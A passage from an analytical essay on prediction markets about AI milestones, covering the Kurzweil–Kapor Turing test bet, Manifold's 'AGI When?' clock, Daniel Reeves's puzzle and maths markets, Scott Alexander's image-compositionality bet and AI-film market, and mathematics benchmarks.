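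The GPT-4.5 study is a problem for this view. Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4.5 to pass as a shy young person, and it did, though nobody had trained it to. A model that plays along also isn't obviously misaligned, since the judges know that one of the candidates is a machine and the rules let every candidate, including the human foils, invent a life story. Kurzweil recognized in 2002 that the machine would have to invent one, and he thought this made its task harder than the foils', because most people can't make up a whole convincing life.

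The leading developers don't have to cooperate, either. Under Kurzweil's rules, whoever calls a session picks the computer, so his side could adapt an open-weight model for the test. One such model, LLaMa, fooled 56% of interrogators with only a prompt.

The remaining argument is about effort. A persona that holds up for eight messages may fail over two hours, when a judge asks for something that developers train models to refuse or returns to a detail from the first ten minutes. The machine must also hide how much it knows. In the study, interrogators were especially accurate when they chose a witness as human because that witness didn't know something. Fixing these problems would take time and money, and the only prize is a $20,000 charity bet. Academic interest has faded too. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), the test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years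 ago.

The traders saw one way around the difficulty, which was for Kapor or Kurzweil to concede. Kapor might do so if he came to believe that AI was intelligent enough to pass, even if no developer had built one that would try. One trader recalled, but disagreed with, a suggestion that it would violate the spirit of the bet for Kapor to win because the AI was too clever to seem human. Kapor's essay supports that trader, because in it he allows that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam but bets that it will fail to imitate a person. Kapor could still concede, but the terms don't oblige him to.

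### The "AGI When?" clock

Doubt about whether anyone will run a test matters more for "AGI When?", because nobody has committed to running one for it. About 1,100 people have traded in this market, which supplies the date for the "Big Clock" on Manifold's AI page. It resolves to the year an AI exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The description lists the Kurzweil–Kapor rules and a Metaculus question as proposed criteria, and its own criteria are marked as a draft.

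Under a literal reading, an AI only has to be capable of passing, and nobody has to give it the test. The trader who sold in 2026 relied on earlier comments for the stricter reading. But without a test, whoever resolves the market would have to judge whether an AI would have passed, and the description includes no method for doing that.

Traders buy shares in individual years up to 2049, and the site combines their prices into one "expected" year. In spring 2025 a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029, got a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, and asked why the expected year was 2031 rather than 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the expected year is a mean. The site multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results, so a small chance of a very late date makes the mean much later. The first trader had worked out where the median was, which is the year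 by which a pass is as likely as not.

A set of separate Manifold markets shows how far apart the two can be. Each asked whether AGI would arrive before a given year, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?* lists their prices for April 2025. Some of them were:

| AGI before | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | 2036 | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 18% | 52% | 65% | 76% | 90% |

The median is in 2028, because the price is 34% for "before 2028" and above 50% for "before 2029". The mean of the whole series is about 2032, counting the last 10% as 2049. *Forecasting AGI* calls this shape reasonable, with the probability rising fast at first and more slowly after 2029. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may be harder than people expected, and governments will have had longer to agree on limits.

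The treatment of the final year therefore strongly affects the headline. In early 2025 a trader asked whether 2049 included later years. Reeves, who had been betting heavily on "after 2025", replied that he was now nervous about losing everything if the true answer was 2051. Other traders told him that the last option normally means "2049 or later", and that someone had already clarified this in the comments. One later said that the market resolves to 2049 if there is no AGI by the end of 2048. The description still doesn't mention this rule. The rule protects people like Reeves, but it also means that a trader who expects AGI in 2150 pulls the mean no later than one who expects it in 2049.

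### How the expected year reached 2046

Comments and trading totals give rough dates for the headline figures:

| When | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 2032 |
| About February 2025 | 2027, then 2029 |
| Early April 2025 | 2031 |
| About May 2025 | 2034 |
| Between May 2025 and May 2026 | 2046 |
| February 2026 or later | 2036 and 2038, order unknown |

The expected year for AGI may have risen sharply to 2046 and then come back down, so the figures don't establish that traders thought AGI was receding while AI improved quickly. Although the copy of Manifold's page showing 2046 was stored in May 2026, its newest comment is older than the February 2026 discussion that appears beside the figures of 2036 and 2038. The 2046 figure may therefore be older than the other two.

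The figure of 2046 is also very hard to square with Reeves's market. Let $p$ be the probability of a pass by the end of 2029. The mean is at its latest when all of $p$ falls in 2029 and all the rest in 2049:

$$2029\,p+2049\,(1-p)=2049-20p$$

The mean can reach 2046 only if $p$ is at most 15%. Reeves's market stood at 54% in June 2026, and an AI that won Kurzweil his bet would surely also count in "AGI When?". With $p$ at 54%, the mean can't be later than about 2038.

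The smaller rise in spring 2025, from 2031 to 2034, is easier to investigate because the separate AGI markets covered the same months. Based on the prices Manifold lists, their median had moved from 2028 to 2029 by June, but the mean implied by the whole series was still about 2032. Traders had become a little less optimistic about the next few years, but not enough to explain a three-year rise.

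Thin trading could explain it. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2028 to 2049 makes the mean later by 0.21 years, so moving about 14 points would add three years. Total trading in "AGI When?" rose from roughly Ṁ970,000 to Ṁ980,000 over the same few weeks, so it took little mana to move the headline year. A trader had already complained on Manifold that the market had no limit orders and that one person could swing the expected year if nobody was ready to push it back. At the time, 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, and it jumped to 13% as the trader was writing. In 2026, two Manifold copies with the same comments showed different headline years, 2036 and 2038.

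Getting from 2034 to 2046 this way would have required a much larger shift, moving about 57 percentage points, more than half of the market's probability, from the late 2020s to the last option. Total trading grew by roughly Ṁ120,000 after May 2025, so a few determined traders could conceivably have done it, but anyone who noticed could have made a very profitable trade against them.

Doubts about the test would also lead traders to bet on the last option, and at least one trader sold for that reason. But the same doubts apply to Reeves's market, and they did not bring its price anywhere near 15%.

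Manifold could also have changed how it calculates the headline figure, or displayed it wrongly for a while. In spring 2025, the trader who explained the mean checked it roughly against the prices of the individual years and got about 2031, so the calculation was working then. Nobody can repeat that check for the 2046 figure because the surviving copy doesn't include those prices. There is also no announcement of a change, so this evidence isn't enough to establish what caused the 2046 figure.

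## Markets judged by tests their creators wrote

Settling Kurzweil's bet requires a foundation, a committee and days of interviews. Daniel Reeves, who runs Manifold's main market on the bet, has also opened markets that he can settle himself by giving puzzles to a chatbot and marking its answers. Traders in these markets can assume the test will take place, but they have to predict which puzzles people will choose and how strictly Reeves will mark the answers.

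Accrue lists five of these markets:

| Question | Traders | Mana traded | Last listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI solve "confusing but elementary" geometry problems in 2024? | 308 | Ṁ280,000 | 5%, resolved |
| The same, "strict LLM version" | 34 | Ṁ27,000 | 4%, resolved |
| Does o3 make egregious errors? | 158 | Ṁ121,000 | 99%, resolved |
| Does GPT-5-Thinking make them on pure-text queries? | 174 | Ṁ61,000 | 95%, resolved |
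| Does AI beat technical people who aren't mathematicians at maths? | 60 | Ṁ10,000 | 29%, open |

The list gives the markets' prices but not how they resolved. With prices this close to 0% or 100%, the geometry markets almost certainly resolved NO and the markets on egregious errors almost certainly resolved YES.

### Geometry problems and egregious errors

The larger geometry market was about "AI" and the smaller one about "an LLM", a large language model. In the maths market, Reeves let models write and run code "since we're not asking about LLMs specifically", so the LLM geometry market probably excluded code and other outside tools. By the end, traders gave AI about a one-in-twenty chance in both geometry markets.

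A smaller Manifold market, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, pointed in the same direction. With only 37 traders, it gave a 95% chance that people would still be able to write simple reasoning tasks at the end of 2024 that most humans could solve but the top language models could not.

The markets on egregious errors gave YES an easier job. Read plainly, their titles need only one bad enough mistake, and anyone holding YES has a reason to go looking for it. Suppose a model can handle 99% of the easy questions that people might think of, and traders try 200 of them, chosen independently. The chance that at least one defeats it is

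$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Final prices of 99% and 95% are therefore compatible with models that rarely fail. They show that somebody could find a failure, which is worth knowing if you plan to rely on the model, but they don't measure how common failures are. The words "pure-text queries" in the GPT-5-Thinking title exclude mistakes in reading pictures, so that model apparently made egregious errors on text alone.

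Scott Alexander also used the phrase "egregious errors", and defined it, in his Manifold market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. The market resolves YES if he, or someone else in that role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Alexander excluded "bizarre hacking-like tricks", such as the string SolidGoldMagikarp, which some older models read as a single rare token and reacted to strangely.

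Traders still argued about that definition. One pointed out that the last letter of such a string is a straightforward question for a human, and wondered what else Alexander might exclude. When no answer came, someone opened a duplicate market without the exception. Another trader was about 99% sure that such markets would resolve according to "how folks are vibing at the time".

The average teenager was also a hard standard to apply. Marcus had suggested that a bright, patient seven-year-old could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with eight discs. That takes at least $2^8-1=255$ moves. Isaac King, a Manifold user, tried it and made no mistakes but found it tedious. King expected that models would soon manage eight discs and fail only at ten or twelve. Teenagers could in principle make the 4,095 moves that twelve discs require, but almost none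 would sit through it. Someone else proposed counting the invention of new chess pieces in the middle of a game as an egregious error, but a trader admitted to having done that as a teenager while playing blindfold.

By about June 2025 the price was 43%, and traders disagreed about how the market would resolve if it had to that day. One thought o3 could handle Marcus's recent questions, while another said it was still very easy to trip up. Yet Reeves's market on o3 finished at 99%. The two markets used the same phrase and, for a while, concerned the same model, but Alexander required three obvious questions with repeated failures on each, which are much harder to find than one embarrassing answer.

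### A maths test built around one person

Reeves wrote much fuller rules for the maths market, *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?*, which he opened in December 2025. To "Pareto-dominate" someone is to be at least as good at everything and better at something. Commenters had until 10 January 2026 to pose a problem that Reeves could solve and the leading models could not, and the market would resolve NO if they found one. Reeves wrote in *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, an article also from December 2025, that AI seemed to have overtaken him at all mathematics, and he gave a 67% chance that nobody would find a counterexample.

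He has a degree in mathematics and computer science and a doctorate in algorithmic game theory, but considered himself average at maths among his technical friends. The bar was also much lower than in his market on superhuman mathematics, where AI has to match a team of Fields medallists. He promised not to bet.

The AI side was GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and only one of them had to succeed. Each could run code but had only one attempt, so a model that corrected itself after being asked "are you sure?" had failed. Reeves could take hints from people and use AI, as long as he judged afterwards that he had contributed meaningfully and would have found the answer alone in about two full days. He ruled out trick questions and promised to debate merely misleading ones case by case.

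The ban on nudges had one exception. A model that needed a nudge hadn't lost to Reeves if he would have given the same wrong answer and needed the same nudge. A puzzle in his article shows why he wanted this exception. A swimmer in a round lake wants to reach the shore before a man with a chainsaw can run round to meet her. She can circle near the centre until he is directly opposite, then swim straight for the bank, which works if her speed is more than about 24% of his. She does better by leaving her small circle along a tangent, which makes him run further, so that about 22% is enough. All three models gave the first answer, which looks optimal, and found the improvement once they knew that one existed. Reeves said he would have done exactly the same.

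Isaac King asked what would happen if Reeves could solve a problem very reliably and the AI got it right only 10% of the time. Reeves suggested that an AI should count as failing if it was wrong in more than half of fresh sessions. Someone then asked how reliable Reeves was in a fresh session. There is no equivalent figure for a person, because people can't take the same test twice without remembering the first attempt. Reeves began to consider resolving the market to a percentage instead, using the best model's success rate on the hardest problem he could reliably solve.

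Several proposed problems failed to settle the market. One trader bought Ṁ150 of NO and suggested asking for the largest number of pieces that a single flat cut can make from a bagel. The answer is two. GPT-5.2 got it wrong without web search, but Gemini got it right, and one correct model was enough to rule the problem out. Gemini answered six when asked the same question about a fork. A trader found a way to get seven pieces from a sufficiently curved fork, and then nine. Under the rules, this didn't count as a defeat for AI because the trader wasn't Reeves, who struggles to visualise such shapes and thought Gemini was better at it than he was.

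### The digit problem

The only serious candidate came from a user called TotalVerb. The problem was to prove that any string of digits can be reduced to a single digit in at most three steps. Each step consists of cutting the string into pieces and adding them up, so 124 can become 12 + 4 = 16.

Cutting the string into single digits gives the smallest possible sum, but a larger sum can be better if it contains a lot of zeros. Reeves overlooked this when he built what he thought was a counterexample: a string of ones so long that its digits add up to another string of ones, whose digits add up to 1,111,111,111. Adding the digits a third time gives 10, which still has two digits. He realised his mistake after TotalVerb told him that the greedy method of always cutting into single digits wasn't good enough.

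For example, adding the single digits in a string of 199 ones gives 199, then 19, then 10, then 1, which is one step too many. But if 89 pairs of ones stay joined as 11s, the first sum is 89 × 11 + 21 = 1,000, and the second is 1.

The proof that Reeves eventually posted, slightly simplified, works like this:

1. Let $S$ be the sum of the single digits. If $S$ is below 100, adding single digits three times is enough, because the results are at most 99, 18 and 9.
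2. If $S$ is 100 or more, consider joining two neighbouring digits, $a$ and $b$. Their contribution rises from $a+b$ to $10a+b$, an increase of $9a$, which is never more than 81.
3. Join the digits in pairs, starting either from the first digit or from the second. Every digit except the last begins a pair in one of these two arrangements, so the better arrangement raises the sum to at least
$$S+\frac{9(S-9)}{2}=5.5S-40.5$$
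4. Make the joins one at a time. The sum climbs from $S$ in jumps of at most 81. The next number that consists of a 1 or a 2 followed by zeros is never more than $5S$, so the sum must reach it, and overshoots by at most 80.
5. The result starts with 1 or 2 and has zeros everywhere except perhaps in the last two places, so its digits add up to at most 18. The third step brings that down to 9 or less.

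TotalVerb thought the proof worked. The market should then have resolved NO, but Reeves had been stuck, had talked the problem through at length with GPT-5.2, and felt that "all the actual good ideas" had come from the AI.

GPT-5.2 hadn't clearly solved it alone, either. Reeves got a proof from it without contributing any mathematics and asked TotalVerb to judge it. TotalVerb said the proof made no sense. Its central claim seemed to be that one step could reduce any number in a large class to two digits, but that class includes a string of 102 ones, which one step can't reduce below 102. In Reeves's experience, Claude was "pretty hopeless" and Gemini needed close guidance.

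Reeves was now inclined to give the AI credit if it could succeed with prompts that gave it no information, such as "keep going". His written rules had prohibited "are you sure?", so he was changing the standard, although he could defend the change by pointing to how much help he had needed himself.

### 25% or 75%

On 23 January 2026, Reeves told Manifold's traders that he was 50% confident he had meaningfully contributed to the proof and 50% confident that he could have found it alone in two days. He multiplied the two probabilities and suggested resolving the market at 25%.

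A trader objected that the answer should be 75%. The rules seemed to require both conditions for a human victory. If they are independent, the probability of a human victory is 25%, but a human victory means NO, so YES should get the other 75%. Reeves's figure is right only if either condition is enough:

$$P(\text{YES})=1-0.5\times0.5=0.75 \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{YES})=0.5\times0.5=0.25$$

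I think most people would find the trader's reading better, because the rule joins the conditions with "and". But neither number is quite right, because the conditions are not independent. Reeves is more likely to have contributed if capable of solving the problem alone. If the two conditions always went together, both readings would give 50%. Requiring both conditions therefore puts YES between 50% and 75%, or higher if GPT-5.2 might have been able to solve the problem unaided.

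After this exchange, the market was at 28%, close to the number Reeves had suggested and far below anything the written rule supports, so traders seem to have been following the judge rather than the rule. The payout on 100 YES shares differed by Ṁ50 between the two readings.

Around June the market was still open, at 29%. In July 2026 Reeves wrote, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, that new models were "shooting past the best humans at much of math and coding". This is consistent with the market's price because only problems posed by 10 January count, and Reeves had said that in fairness later AI successes shouldn't count either. The price therefore concerned one person's share of a proof from the previous winter.

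### Fixing the test in advance

Some creators write tests that leave less to their own judgment. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* used a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 30 wins. A player who leaves the total between 20 and 29 lets the opponent win on the next turn. The creator would use a prompt published in advance, choose the opposing moves at random, and play 20 games. The market would resolve YES if GPT-5 avoided unforced mistakes of this kind in at least 18 of the 20 games.

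Traders can calculate the odds from a rule like that. If the games are independent, a model that plays cleanly 85% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing, and one that plays cleanly 95% of the time has about a 92% chance. Twenty games are too few to separate models near the threshold, but the uncertainty comes from the sample rather than the creator's judgment.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* defined most of its test but not the score needed to pass. The model had to simplify a row of symbols by fixed rules. For example, B# followed by #B disappears, while A# followed by #B becomes #B A#. The creator specified the prompt almost word for word and required at least 20 symbols, so there was little room to argue about any single answer. But the model also needed "good consistency", which the creator would judge, and even a trader who knew that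 GPT-5 would solve 80% of these puzzles wouldn't have known which side to buy.

In a market about Lonpos, a puzzle that involves fitting pieces into a pyramid, traders had until the end of 2025 to find a prompt that made a language model succeed. To keep them from putting most of the solution into the prompt, the creator capped it at 300 words and banned step-by-step coding instructions. The prompt also couldn't tell the model to write a program that finds the answer by brute force. The creator explained on Manifold that a short description and a picture should be enough, as they would be for a child. These limits make the market easier to judge, but one working prompt would still settle it YES, even if hundreds of others had failed.

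### Fresh questions and chosen failures

The best argument for puzzles like these is that a test becomes less informative once models can be trained on it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that it would be trivial to train a model on any one of the simple tasks that models fail. The failures matter, on this view, because the models' existing training wasn't enough for things an elementary-school pupil could work out, which suggests they would also struggle with real novelty. Unlike a published benchmark, a question that the creator invents on the day can test for that.

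It is hard to invent a new problem. TotalVerb's digit problem already had preprints online, and GPT-5.2 found a published result when it searched the web. Reeves told the models not to search and believed that they obeyed, but the problem may still have been in their training data. If GPT-5.2 had produced a perfect proof, Reeves would have had to consider whether it came from that data.

The other advantage is that the judge can answer questions, and Reeves answered many. Traders learned how he would treat code, diagrams and repeated attempts, often in the same thread. People can also settle what a test should measure before a disputed example arises. On Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, which runs to the end of 2026, someone proposed giving the model a password and telling it never to reveal the password. A user, Benx, objected that this tested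 gullibility, not reasoning, and that most humans would give up the password for $10,000. Another user rejected the first objection and proposed counting bribed humans as failures.

The creator of Manifold's *Will multiple credible sources claim GPT-5 is sentient?* promised not to bet because the criteria were too subjective. Not betting addresses the suspicion that a judge will rule for profit, but it doesn't make the criteria any less subjective. Reeves, for example, had no mana at stake and still couldn't decide.

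Choosing questions because models fail them is a more basic problem. While models have odd gaps, a determined search for those gaps makes them look worse than they are in ordinary use. Once the short puzzles stop working, the same method can make models look better than they are. The user who posed one of the rejected problems, about whether a grid of rotating mirrors could act as a computer, made this second point to Reeves in January 2026. Gemini had said yes, given a vague reason, and declined to show how the grid would multiply 11 by 37. Reeves thought the problem was underspecified and that he couldn't improve on Gemini's answer. The user accepted that bagel puzzles no longer caught AI out, but thought people were still much better at long, open-ended mathematical work, and that no problem short enough to post in a comment could demonstrate this.

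## Scott Alexander's picture bet and his market on AI-made films

Reeves's commenters wrote their problems when the models were already available to try, whereas Scott Alexander set his test three years ahead. In June 2022 he chose five prompts for image generators and bet a reader $100 that a model would manage at least three of them by June 2025. He won, although he had to take back a first claim of victory in September 2022. In early 2023 he also opened a Manifold market on whether AI would be able to make a good full-length film from a prompt. That market depends on his own judgement of quality, without a list or a pass mark.

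### Five prompts, ten tries each

OpenAI had just released DALL·E 2, which tended to draw everything a prompt mentioned but confuse how those things were related. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability it lacked compositionality. Alexander expected image models to gain it within months through ordinary progress. A commenter called Vitor thought it would require a real internal model of the world, and offered to bet.

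In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander based his reasoning on how earlier objections had held up. Gary Marcus had published prompts that the language model GPT-2 answered wrongly. Alexander gave nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He allowed that Marcus could still be right about intelligence, since every flaw a critic lists can be fixed in a program that still doesn't understand anything.

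The five prompts, slightly reworded, were:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

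On 1 June 2025, Alexander would pick the best model available and generate ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

These terms were strict about detail and lenient about reliability. A model that draws a prompt correctly with probability $r$ passes it with probability

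$$1-(1-r)^{10}$$

so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time passes about half the time. Luck could therefore matter a good deal. When Alexander had the prompts run on Google's Parti in 2022, it passed two and got a third right on the eleventh image.

### The bell, the lipstick and the orange ball

In September 2022 Alexander announced the result in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Another Google model, Imagen, had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead.

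Commenters objected that the pictures weren't right. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to compare each picture with its prompt, and found that only the cat clearly passed. Surge judged DALL·E 3 in January 2024, and Alexander judged Imagen 3 after its results appeared that December. The objections were:

| Prompt | Imagen (Surge) | DALL·E 3 (Surge) | Imagen 3 (Alexander) |
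|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Bird on the head, no key in its mouth | No key | Not stained glass |
| Cat | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Llama | Raters split 5 to 5 over the bell | No bell near the tail | Passed |
| Fox | No lipstick, not a 3D render | Lipstick or holding, never clearly both | No lipstick |
| Farmer | No farmer, no cathedral, ball too orange | Passed | Passed |

The raters who rejected the best llama picture doubted that the globe on the animal's rear was a bell, or that it was attached to the llama. Some thought the robot rider looked more like a teenager than a child.

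Alexander had judged Imagen's farmer generously. He pointed out that the robot wore a little hat, and argued that asking for a robot had made a farmer harder to draw. Yet in the same post he denied DALL·E 2 credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. Surge also had 20 raters compare the two models' robot pictures without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two, one of them the farmer, whereas Alexander had credited Imagen with three and DALL·E 2 with none.

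In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242*, Alexander defended Google against Marcus's suggestion that it had tricked him, but agreed Marcus had a fair point that five examples can establish little. After Surge's survey, he retracted the claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes. Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* reproduces the post in which he did this.

### Trading on Edwin Chen's verdict

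Alexander's forecasting contest for 2023 included a question on whether an image model would win the bet that year, as judged by Edwin Chen, the head of Surge. Manifold and Metaculus both hosted versions of the question. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, from 85 people. Alexander later gave the prediction-market figure as 62%, presumably Manifold's price.

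Edwin Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, judged that DALL·E 3 passed two of the five prompts and Midjourney passed none, so both failed the bet. Traders were furious, and one called him an asshole.

If either of two pictures of the fox had passed, DALL·E 3 would have satisfied a third prompt and YES would have won. Edwin Chen showed both to people who write image prompts for Surge, without telling them what the pictures were meant to show. In one, they saw a fox floating in front of the astronaut, and one person mentioned its red lipstick. In the other, they saw the astronaut holding the fox, but took the red at its mouth for a cherry or a tongue.

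Surge also used blind descriptions in 2022, but they were less convincing. Nobody who described an Imagen cat picture mentioned a factory, yet most raters accepted cat pictures once they saw the prompt. People leave things out when they describe a picture, so an omission is weak evidence, whereas the fox descriptions are much stronger evidence because they contradicted the prompt. Edwin Chen did not mark everything harshly. He passed the farmer prompt on the strength of two pictures out of ten, though he remarked that the basketballs even in those two could have been redder.

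The 62% price therefore looks more reasonable than the outcome suggests, since DALL·E 3 came within one picture of winning. The 90% on Metaculus is harder to defend, because the question was about satisfying Edwin Chen, who had already rejected a llama picture that half of his own raters accepted.

No Manifold price survives from around the first announcement, the retraction or the final result. The Metaculus question did not open until December 2022, after the retraction. The archived copy of Edwin Chen's post is missing its charts of both markets.

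### Five out of five

Alexander had probably won the bet by December 2024. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, credited the model with getting four of the five prompts right, using only four images for each. Alexander counted three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win, but he couldn't reach Edwin Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its end date.

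On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It got all five right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The ball's colour was still a little doubtful, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

GPT-4o did far better than the terms required. A model with a 50% chance of drawing a prompt correctly on each try would almost certainly win under the ten-try rule, but would have only about a 3% chance of getting all five right on the first try.

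Alexander then tried a harder prompt, which asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a specified headline, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the specific bet but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality. The failed fox picture supports that objection. Alexander answered that people also lose track of a long prompt after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was the right one.

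### A studio film from one prompt

Alexander's film market is about whether an AI will be able to "generate a full high-quality movie to a prompt" in early 2028. His example prompt is for a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The description in Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* requires a film more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film. It may show signs of being AI-made as long as it's "pretty good", and the AI can be private if someone confirms that it exists.

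This market is much larger than the one on the Olympiad. It had 4,463 traders and about Ṁ12.2 million in volume by June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. The prices that can be dated are:

| When | Price of YES | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | about 30% | An unexplained fall since late 2023 |
| Mid-February 2024 | about 40% | OpenAI announced Sora |
| Around the turn of 2025 | 37% to 40% | Traders were arguing about Sora's errors |
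| Late May 2025 | 38% | Google released Veo 3 |
| About April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI announced Sora's closure |
| June 2026 | 32% | |

Veo 3 produced eight-second clips with sound, and traders excitedly posted examples. One trader noted that the price had hardly changed and took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated. Another replied, correctly, that one case of the price holding steady couldn't show that.

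The fall to 26% is difficult to assign to one cause because no price survives from the ten months before it. Sora's closure in March 2026 certainly prompted some selling. One trader admitted buying NO on the news, perhaps too hastily. Others pointed out that OpenAI was ending products that lost money, not necessarily its video research, and that Google's Veo had overtaken Sora anyway. The price had partly recovered by June, which fits this less pessimistic view.

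### Nine hundred clips

Much of the argument on Manifold has been about length. A two-hour film lasts 7,200 seconds, which is 900 clips of eight seconds. If a system gets each clip right with probability $r$ and never redoes a clip, the whole film comes out right with probability $r^{900}$. An even chance of success therefore requires an $r$ of about 99.92%.

The requirement is far weaker if the system can recognise a bad clip and try again. Around the turn of 2025, a trader on Manifold argued that one good clip in 50 might be enough if a second AI threw out the rest, and that cost would then be the limit. An opponent found it hard to imagine a generator that mostly produced rubbish but met Hollywood standards 2% of the time.

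A hobbyist tested something close to this in the summer of 2026 and described it in *Can an LLM make a feature-length movie on its own*. The project used the language models Fable and Sol, and a Google video generator that costs $0.10 a second and makes clips of 4 to 12 seconds. The finished film would cost $645.40 at that price, so it runs about 108 minutes. Another 45,007 seconds of footage went unused, which means about one second in eight was used. The total came to $5,146, which is very little for a film. But the writer thought video generators were "pretty bad", and paying for more attempts doesn't help if none of them is good enough.

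Discarding bad clips also doesn't make the good ones match. In 2025 traders complained that a character's voice changed from one clip to the next, and that turning a screenplay into a watchable list of shots takes a director's judgment. Others expected those problems to be solved. One argued that going from one minute to an hour should be easier than reaching the first minute, because by then a model has learned most of what it needs to know about the physical world.

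FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, considered a YES very unlikely in *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* (2026). It cited *Hell Grind* and *Dreams of Violets*, AI-made films of 95 and 75 minutes, which took thousands of manual generations and heavy human editing. Reviewers still complained of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. However, FutureSearch's version of the question is somewhat harder than Alexander's because it adds a minimum length of 90 minutes.

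Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, were more optimistic but allowed more time. They gave a 70% chance of a film of this kind by the end of 2029. For early 2028, they gave the same chance of a script alone.

### Prompt, human help and "pretty good"

In April 2026, Alexander's description was the same as it had been more than a year earlier, and he had added no clarification. In 2025 a trader asked him whether "a prompt" could be anything that fits into a model's context window, which might include an entire screenplay. Other traders answered that the Star Trek example implied a short request and that the AI would have to write its own script. That is the natural reading, but it isn't a ruling by Alexander.

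Traders have also had to guess how much human help a film can have and still count. In 2026 one asked whether a film would count if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scripted it and edited it together from short clips. Another thought it would, no matter how much work went into building the system, as long as one person could then order a film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. Alexander's own remarks support this view. In February 2024 he sketched on Astral Codex Ten what he called the dumbest possible method, in which GPT-4 writes a plot summary and expands it into a hundred scenes, and Sora generates a minute for each. He thought this needed incremental improvement more than a grand breakthrough. Since he offered it as a route to YES, he probably didn't mean to reject every system made of several models.

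Other creators wrote clearer rules. Manifold's *Another way of putting it* allows prompts of up to 2,048 characters and excludes any film for which a person stitches scenes together or picks the best shot. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality* uses *The Room*, a famously bad film, as its standard and requires a minimally coherent plot. That market traded at 68% around September 2024, when Alexander's was probably near 40%. If so, traders thought Alexander's quality requirement lowered the chance of YES by nearly 30 percentage points.

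That makes "pretty good" the most important phrase in the description, and traders disagreed about what it meant. One thought the film only had to be coherent enough for viewers to follow. Another thought it had to feel like a real studio film, apart from some harmless habit that gives the AI away, such as a favourite camera angle. A large NO holder wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that they were relying partly on Alexander to interpret "high quality" and "to a prompt" honestly.

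The picture bet gives some idea of how Alexander judges. In September 2022, with $100 at stake, he was too generous but gave way when outsiders disagreed. In 2024 he marked Imagen 3 more strictly than the LessWrong post had. The bet also required only three correct prompts, so GPT-4o would still have passed with four if Gwern had called the ball orange. The film market has no such margin if half the viewers enjoy a film and half find it dull. Alexander could ask a panel to decide, as Surge did with the llama, but the market's wording doesn't commit him to that.

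## Mathematics markets from benchmark scores to open problems

A program can check most answers on a mathematics benchmark, so the rules of a market on benchmark scores can be little more than a threshold and a date. Markets on famous unsolved problems need someone to accept a proof, and many also need someone to decide whether a person or an AI found it. Both issues became practical in the autumn of 2026, when AI helped settle two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

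In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Their final forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. This accuracy is less impressive because they could revise their forecasts until the deadline, and models were already scoring over 90% by late 2024.

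### FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI launched a much harder benchmark, FrontierMath, in late 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of unpublished problems, which can take an expert hours or days. The best models solved under 2% of them. Manifold's *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* resolved YES in February 2025.

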